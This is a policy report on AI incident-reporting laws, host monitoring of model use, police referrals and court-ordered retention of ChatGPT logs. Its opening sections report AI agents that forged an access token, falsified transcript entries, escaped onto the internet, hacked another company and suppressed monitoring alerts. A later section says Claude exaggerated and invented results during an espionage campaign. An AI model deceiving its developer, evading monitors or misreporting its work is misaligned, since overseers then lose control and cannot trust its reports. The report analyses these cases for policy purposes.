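Under SB 53, incidents involving model weights or loss of control must be reported only if they cause physical harm, and nobody was physically harmed in July. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents for several days, but that alone didn't require a report.

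The intrusion resembled the events in the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, but it was too small to qualify. The definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But there must be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price.

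That leaves deception, whose conditions must all apply at once. In July, before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their evidence, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". In July the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena left the question open. Later evidence makes deception more likely. The agents had falsified entries in some of their transcripts, and OpenAI reports that on 26 June an agent used a forged access token to get administrator rights on an internal server. OpenAI could reply that the false entries seem to have been small tests, and that using a forged token on a server does not amount to deceiving the company.

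The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. The agents defeated the controls that should have kept them off the internet, but they did so mainly by exploiting software flaws, which needn't involve deceiving anyone. The forged token is therefore better evidence of such deception than the agents' later escape.

An exception covers behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but not behaviour in every test. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's hacking test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. On that reading, the exception doesn't apply, but it might if "this behavior" means hacking in general.

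Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion with limited financial losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. However, hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes that behaviour. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had no duty to report, although a cautious company might have reported anyway.

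Earlier versions of both state laws matched the intrusion more closely. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the bill, lawmakers added the requirement of death or bodily injury in late amendments. Without it, losing control of the agents would have been enough. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act as first passed covered a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final version adopted California's wording. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his stricter earlier bill, would also have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

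A more recent disclosure may fit the deception clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this in ordinary internal use, the exception for evaluations would not apply. Whether the clause covered the incident would then depend on whether the agents used deception and how much risk that deception demonstrated.

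### When the deadline starts

If the law had required OpenAI to report the July events, and the New York, EU and California deadlines had all applied, the due dates would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident.

| Start of the clock | 72 hours (New York) | 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
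| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face on 5 July, so a report whose deadline ran from that date could have covered only the takeover of OpenAI's server. Under a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on the day the agents reached the internet, three days before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's deadline, it could have arrived a week after the intrusion ended. An early report might not have prevented anything, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to stop a test.

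SB 53's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, but the law doesn't define discovery. A company could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it knows that every condition applies, including the increase in catastrophic risk. New York's reporting period starts with a determination that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate. Wiley's summary says it can also start when the company learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, which makes it harder for a company to delay its report by putting off a determination.

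Neither definition specifies whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, the staff who handled the June alert knew more than the leaders responsible for incident response. NHTSA's order on car crashes is less ambiguous, because even unverified information counts as notice.

### What the authorities did

There is no public record of OpenAI filing an incident report about the intrusion with Cal OES, the EU's AI Office or any other authority, though it may have filed one in confidence. On 10 August, before METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of falsified transcripts, Cal OES official Jonathan Snow told lawmakers that the intrusion fell below the threshold. In September, Cal OES still defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

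The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and that none of the three incidents triggered California's law, SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted without an incident report. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that his office opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. He sued the company on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.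 Boone reports that Bonta calls this a public nuisance, calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

A subpoena can compel far more information than the few lines SB 53 requires in an incident report. But Bonta's office opened its investigation only after OpenAI publicly identified its own models.

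### Summaries of internal risks, and whistleblowers

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, which could inform the state before anyone is hurt. The summaries are due every three months, though developers can propose a different "reasonable schedule". Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports.

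The summaries can only be as good as the assessments behind them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess internal risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but the law doesn't set minimum standards for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to assess less, or less rigorously, because they then have less to report.

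The summaries may also remain inside Cal OES, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries with other government agencies.

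The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to prevent them from reporting. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

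Large developers must also provide an internal channel where employees can report anonymously. They must update the reporting employee every month on the investigation and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those the employee has accused.

An OpenAI employee who handled the June alert might have qualified for this protection. They would not have needed to prove that a reportable incident had occurred, but they would have needed grounds to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, or that OpenAI had broken the law. An engineer with no safety duties would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

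### Thresholds, over-reporting and secrecy

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the state laws is that a company has no duty to report until it has settled difficult questions about deception and risk, even though reports are meant to help answer those questions. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. They also suggest covering events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, or expose failures of safety and security.

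The best argument for Cal OES's position is that a lower threshold could overwhelm a small office with minor reports. Security teams investigate suspicious activity all the time, and few alerts lead to anything like the July intrusion. Arnold and Llerena reply that the existing reports are so short that the law could cover many more events without adding much work. Companies could submit less urgent reports periodically or in aggregate.

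NHTSA's experience with car crashes suggests that a regulator can start with a broad rule and narrow it later, if it has the power to change the rule. New York's office can write regulations, including on what a company must report after an incident. Cal OES can only accept equivalent federal rules in place of California's. The state reviews SB 53's definitions every year, but that review covers which models and companies count as "frontier", not which incidents count as critical.

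*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wants a stricter law that requires monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious events such as break-ins. This would correct a flaw in any law that requires companies to report incidents only once they discover them, because companies that monitor less will discover fewer incidents. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than their competitors. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". California could limit the monitoring duty to large developers, as it does with safety frameworks, but that would leave smaller frontier developers unmonitored.

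Incident reports are also kept confidential because they might describe flaws that nobody has fixed. The California Legislature exempted these reports from public records law partly on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for secrecy but want authorities to share reports with the federal government, allied countries and companies exposed to the same flaw. They note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

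They also want public discussion where it is safe. The July intrusion supports their view, since independent researchers later found activity that OpenAI's report had not fully described. California's anonymised yearly summaries are unlikely to allow that kind of checking, because there are so few frontier developers that any detailed description of an incident could identify the company. Publishing a fuller report once the company has fixed the flaw would address the security concern, but not every concern about trade secrets.

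### Federal bills and the states

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local reported in September. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for important records about the intrusion but had received little. By October, according to Duball, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers.

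On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The bill's effect on the incident rules in California and New York is therefore unsettled.

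SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Cal OES can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict. A federal law with its own reporting duty could replace several state deadlines with one. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating such a duty, developers would no longer have to tell any American authority about even the incidents SB 53 now covers.

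## How AI companies watch the use of their models

California's and New York's incident laws mainly cover failures of a company's own models and safeguards. But a company that runs a model on its own servers (a host) processes every request its customers make, so it may be the first to learn that a customer is planning a crime. Hosts already monitor these requests and mostly decide for themselves what to look for and whom to tell.

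### What a host can see

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who opened the account, and whether several accounts share a card or an email address | Whether the details are genuine, and who is using the account now |
| Network address | Roughly where a request came from | The user's real location, if they connect through a relay |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and what the model replied | Whether the user was serious, and what they did next |
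| Tool calls | What the model tried to do, and the results that came back | Any effects that the results don't mention |
| Times and number of requests | Working hours, sudden bursts of activity, and speeds no person could type at | Who or what produced the pattern |

Account records can lead investigators to the wrong party. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's account records would have led first to the key's owner, who was a victim.

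A host also sees only what happens on its own service, so if someone splits a project between two companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence.

### From an automatic flag to an investigator

People can't read millions of messages a day, so hosts start with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of prohibited use. A classifier can block a reply before the user sees it or flag the conversation for later review.

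Reviewers then look at the whole account, because requests that seem harmless one at a time may form a pattern. The last stage is a human investigation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a policy statement from April 2026, reserves in-depth investigation for a small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI may then ban the user or, if it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, report the case to the police.

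Each stage depends on the one before it. Investigators never see a dangerous conversation that the classifier missed, unless they find it another way.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems that nobody had trained a classifier to recognise. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

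1. A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as its language and a one-sentence summary of the request. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, often thousands. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of a set of centre points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats.
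4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that could still identify someone.
6. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down.

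In one example from a public set of chats, a user wanted a caption for a video about marketing a small business. Clio put the request in a group about writing social media captions, and put that group under digital marketing. An analyst would see the group's description and size, but not the user's message.

The 2024 tests gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorting 19,476 invented chats into 20 ordinary subjects | 94 per cent correct, against 5 per cent for guessing |
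| Sorting 19,488 invented chats into 18 harmful subjects | 84 per cent correct |
| Summarising 200 real conversations, checked by people | 96 per cent accurate |
| Removing private information from 5,000 real conversations | Present in about 10 per cent of the conversations, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions |

Claude both wrote and sorted the invented chats, which may have made them easier to sort than real ones. The human check of real conversations is more reassuring, though much smaller. The privacy test was also judged by a model, which had correctly classified 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no formal mathematical guarantee of privacy.

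A minimum group size also gives little protection if one person controls most of the accounts in a group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from Clio's descriptions, and gives 50 chats as an example minimum.

These protections apply when Anthropic studies general usage. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy figures therefore don't apply to the searches most likely to get someone banned or reported. Anthropic says it doesn't ban accounts automatically because of a Clio group.

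In one such search, Clio found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them.

Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers flagged only 60 per cent of conversations in a group about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues picked out groups where the classifiers seemed to be failing, and not every conversation in them necessarily broke the rules, so these figures are not error rates for the whole system.

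Anthropic later used Clio's method for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. For security, it has added a threat intelligence team that investigates particular groups of attackers, and in November 2025 it was developing systems to detect autonomous cyberattacks earlier. Clio could not do this security work alone because it finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

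### Attributing an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

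Anthropic's records were most useful for working out how the hackers had used Claude. At peak times the accounts sent several requests a second, too many for a person at a keyboard. Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The records were less reliable about what the hackers had achieved, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. A model's report of a successful theft in a transcript is therefore not proof that the theft happened, and the victim's own logs are better evidence.

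Anthropic's report doesn't explain why the company blamed China. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security.
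- It mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. The overlap in infrastructure may be the strongest of the reasons he gave, but that depends on details Anthropic hasn't published. The working hours would fit anyone in the same time zone, and a careful impostor could imitate both the hours and the holiday. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor.

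Anthropic's report gave outside experts little to check. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that it lacked indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, an organisation couldn't tell whether it had been a victim. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would help those partners but wouldn't inform the public debate over who was responsible.

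Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the model's work had been. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is therefore based on Anthropic's own reading of its records.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely monitored American model, when they had private ones, and suggested that they might have wanted to be seen. There is no direct evidence of that motive. They may have preferred Claude's abilities and accepted the risk of detection.

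Anthropic has since published more evidence. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise and compares the company's attribution of a Russian espionage operation with public reporting on a known group. Anthropic also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals run operations that used to require a skilled team.

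### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, according to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

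The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees read the conversations, which described scenarios of gun violence, and that some recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders declined. It credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

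A test of imminence suits a person who might attack tonight, but it would exclude someone whose attack was almost eight months away, however serious her intentions. OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly on that point, which suggests that the rule was at fault.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she used a second account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public.

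OpenAI had already loosened its criteria before the shooting. A user no longer had to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack for the company to refer them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria, but didn't mention any review of older bans when the criteria changed. Such a review might have brought the account back to investigators' attention before February.

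After the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI didn't say how many led to arrests, how many proved groundless or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including those figures.

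Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers AI chatbots, in June 2026, and it was still before Parliament in October. The bill would require companies to disclose more about their referrals to police but would not require them to make any. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's summary, *Bill C-34*, says that all regulated services would have to describe any procedures they have for alerting police to a risk of death or serious injury, and how often they use them. The bill's equivalent rule for social media refers to criteria for such alerts "if any", so a company without a procedure could comply by saying so.

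In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The company was contesting the order in October, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Until the documents come out, the public has mostly OpenAI's account and press reports to explain the company's decision not to call the police.

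### Should the law require companies to warn the police?

The argument for a legal duty to report starts with the claim that a company hosting a model may have evidence of a planned attack that nobody else has. Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some OpenAI staff thought the shooter's conversations were serious enough to report, which supports this claim.

The host must also distinguish real plans for violence from fiction, jokes and despair. This is difficult because real plans are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. A classifier that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, the police would receive 81 useful warnings and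 about 1,000 mistaken ones.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. OpenAI has published no error rates for its referrals, and the errors that Tamkin and colleagues found came from another company's classifiers in 2024. The disagreement among OpenAI's staff suggests that human reviewers can reach different conclusions from the same chats.

OpenAI says its referrals to law enforcement have helped disrupt violent plots, and it cites two news stories as evidence. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

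His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't see whether the model had encouraged him or whether he was responding to something it had written. The referral may have prevented a murder, but one case doesn't establish how often referrals do so. No one can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

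Supporters of a duty to report also have to explain why voluntary referrals are not enough. Their best answer is that a company now sets its own threshold, can change it without asking anyone, and may want to avoid the publicity of reporting its customers. Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material, but that material is illegal in itself. A violent conversation may be legal, and reporting one means predicting what someone will do.

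A duty to report threats would have to prevent enough harm to justify the surveillance it encourages. If a company risked a penalty for missing a threat but none for a needless report, its safest policy would be to report anything doubtful. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical post by the law firm Edelson, quotes OpenAI's concern that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. People with violent or suicidal thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have directed them to help.

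The same objection applies even to Bill C-34, which would not require companies to warn the police. The bill would make chatbot companies refer users who express an intent to harm themselves or others to suitable crisis services. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article, argues that these services could include the police. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

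Finally, users can avoid a host altogether by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer. No company watches those conversations, so no company could be required to report them. If users rent a server instead, the cloud company normally doesn't read their chats. The users most likely to switch are those who plan carefully, and they may also be the most dangerous.

But the Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT after her ban, and the espionage group used Claude even though, according to Saade, it had private alternatives. Some dangerous users evidently keep using hosted models. These cases can't show how many leave, because a host has no record of what former users do elsewhere.

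The objections are strongest against a law that would make companies search for threats and report every suspicion. A narrower law could require a report only after trained reviewers had judged a threat credible, whether or not it was imminent. It would still have to specify whose judgement counts, since OpenAI's leaders overruled some of their staff. It could also tempt companies to review fewer accounts. Lawmakers would also need to know how many reports are justified. Companies can count the reports they send, but they need the police to tell them what each one led to.

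## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

AI companies normally decide how long to keep their customers' conversations, and many let customers delete them. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. A later order required OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million conversations from users who were not parties to the case.

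The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles its case together with those of several other news publishers. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them to users. OpenAI replies that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law, and that repetition is rare. The training data can show what OpenAI copied, but measuring how often real users received the articles requires the chat logs.

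### Keeping what users had deleted

In January 2025 the publishers complained about the deletions to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence. She refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. In response, OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep the chats without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a privacy law might require deleting the data.

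OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of chats, so the deleted ones would add little. That is true only if the deleted chats resemble the rest. Three days later, in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), Wang repeated a suggestion from the January hearing that someone who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

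People also delete chats about their health, jobs and marriages, and neither judge cited figures on why users delete chats. The court later ordered sampling to investigate the lost data, but the public copy of the publishers' July 2026 motion omits the result (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The table shows which services the two orders covered. The API is the channel through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

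| Service | Order to preserve, May 2025 | Sample of 20 million chats, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered, except temporary and deleted chats |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Covered | Not covered |
| API under an ordinary contract | Covered | Not covered |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not covered | Not covered |
| API under a zero-data-retention contract | Not covered, because OpenAI stores nothing | Not covered |

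OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the company separately stored the chats it kept under the court order and let only a small, audited team of legal and security staff access them.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue to preserve chats from accounts associated with dozens of listed web domains, many of them apparently news sites, wherever the users are.

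### The demand for 20 million chats

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers say they accepted this as a first step. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had promised to hand over all 20 million. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample and give the publishers only the chats that seemed relevant. The search would partly use n-gram matching, which looks for strings of words that a chat shares with an article.

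In its first appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) called the demand one of the largest transfers of private information that a US federal court had ever ordered. It said the publishers conceded that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 chats, might support their claims. OpenAI argued that handing over the rest would expose people's private conversations for no purpose. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

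OpenAI's alternative would have protected far more people, but it would also have let the defendant choose how to test the logs. A search for matching text finds verbatim copying but can miss a close paraphrase, or a false story that ChatGPT attributes to the Times. With the whole sample, the publishers' experts could apply their own tests.

Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. US procedure requires a demand for evidence to be proportionate to the needs of the case. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, which criticises the decision, quotes her main reason on privacy, that OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the case's protective order, which restricts the use of confidential evidence, were not enough. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*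 adds that she relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she noted that it had already spent the time and money to de-identify the entire sample, which weakened its complaint about the burden.

Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but he found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence. His comparison fits the sample better than it would fit the deleted chats, which OpenAI kept only because Wang had ordered it to.

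OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. At a hearing in January, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their articles.

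In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of chats, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the chats dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted text. These chats were therefore more likely than later ones to contain copied articles. The publishers say OpenAI had assembled the larger set by June 2023, and had already de-identified it when it was arguing about the difficulty of de-identifying 20 million chats.

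### Twenty-four verbatim copies

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000, according to PPC Land. The publishers' experts reported rates in the same range, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words long. The count supports OpenAI's claim that nearly all of the sample was irrelevant to verbatim copying. OpenAI had fought to withhold the chats, but it then used the count as one of its main arguments for a ruling in its favour.

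The publishers want to block that argument. In their July motion, they accuse OpenAI of deleting more than a million of the chats selected for the sample and replacing them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 per cent of the sample, although the first group is about 5 per cent and the second less than 4. They say the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages, which are the chats most likely to draw on recent news.

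They also say OpenAI destroyed billions of other consumer chats after the Times sued. At the rate in the sample, each billion chats would have contained about 1,200 verbatim copies, or more if Stein was right about why some users delete chats, but nobody can now check this. In February 2026 Wang described OpenAI's compliance with her May order as an "ongoing issue", though she has not accepted the whole accusation.

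The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs contained, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" repetition of their work. Barring use of the sample fits the alleged fault fairly closely. The finding would establish much more copying than either side's experts found in the surviving chats, so it should require strong proof that OpenAI meant to destroy evidence. OpenAI denies obstructing the case and accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

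That motion was still pending on 4 September, when both sides asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### One medical chat and three demands

The same conflict can arise over a single chat. Suppose that in 2028 a hospital in Lyon uses a chatbot to decide how urgently emergency patients need a doctor, a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. A woman types that she is 14 weeks pregnant, has a severe headache and is the only vet in her village. The chatbot ranks her as non-urgent.

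The AI Act requires the hospital to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the hospital can hold only the personal data it needs, and health data gets extra protection. Four months later, another patient sues the chatbot's maker, claiming that the chatbot treats headaches in pregnancy as less serious than they are, and asks to see every similar chat.

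The two laws conflict less with each other than with the lawsuit's need for evidence. The AI Act doesn't expressly require the hospital to keep the full text, and its minimum retention period doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The hospital could keep the time, the software version and the urgency rank, and delete the woman's words. But then the other patient's lawyer couldn't tell whether she had mentioned the headache.

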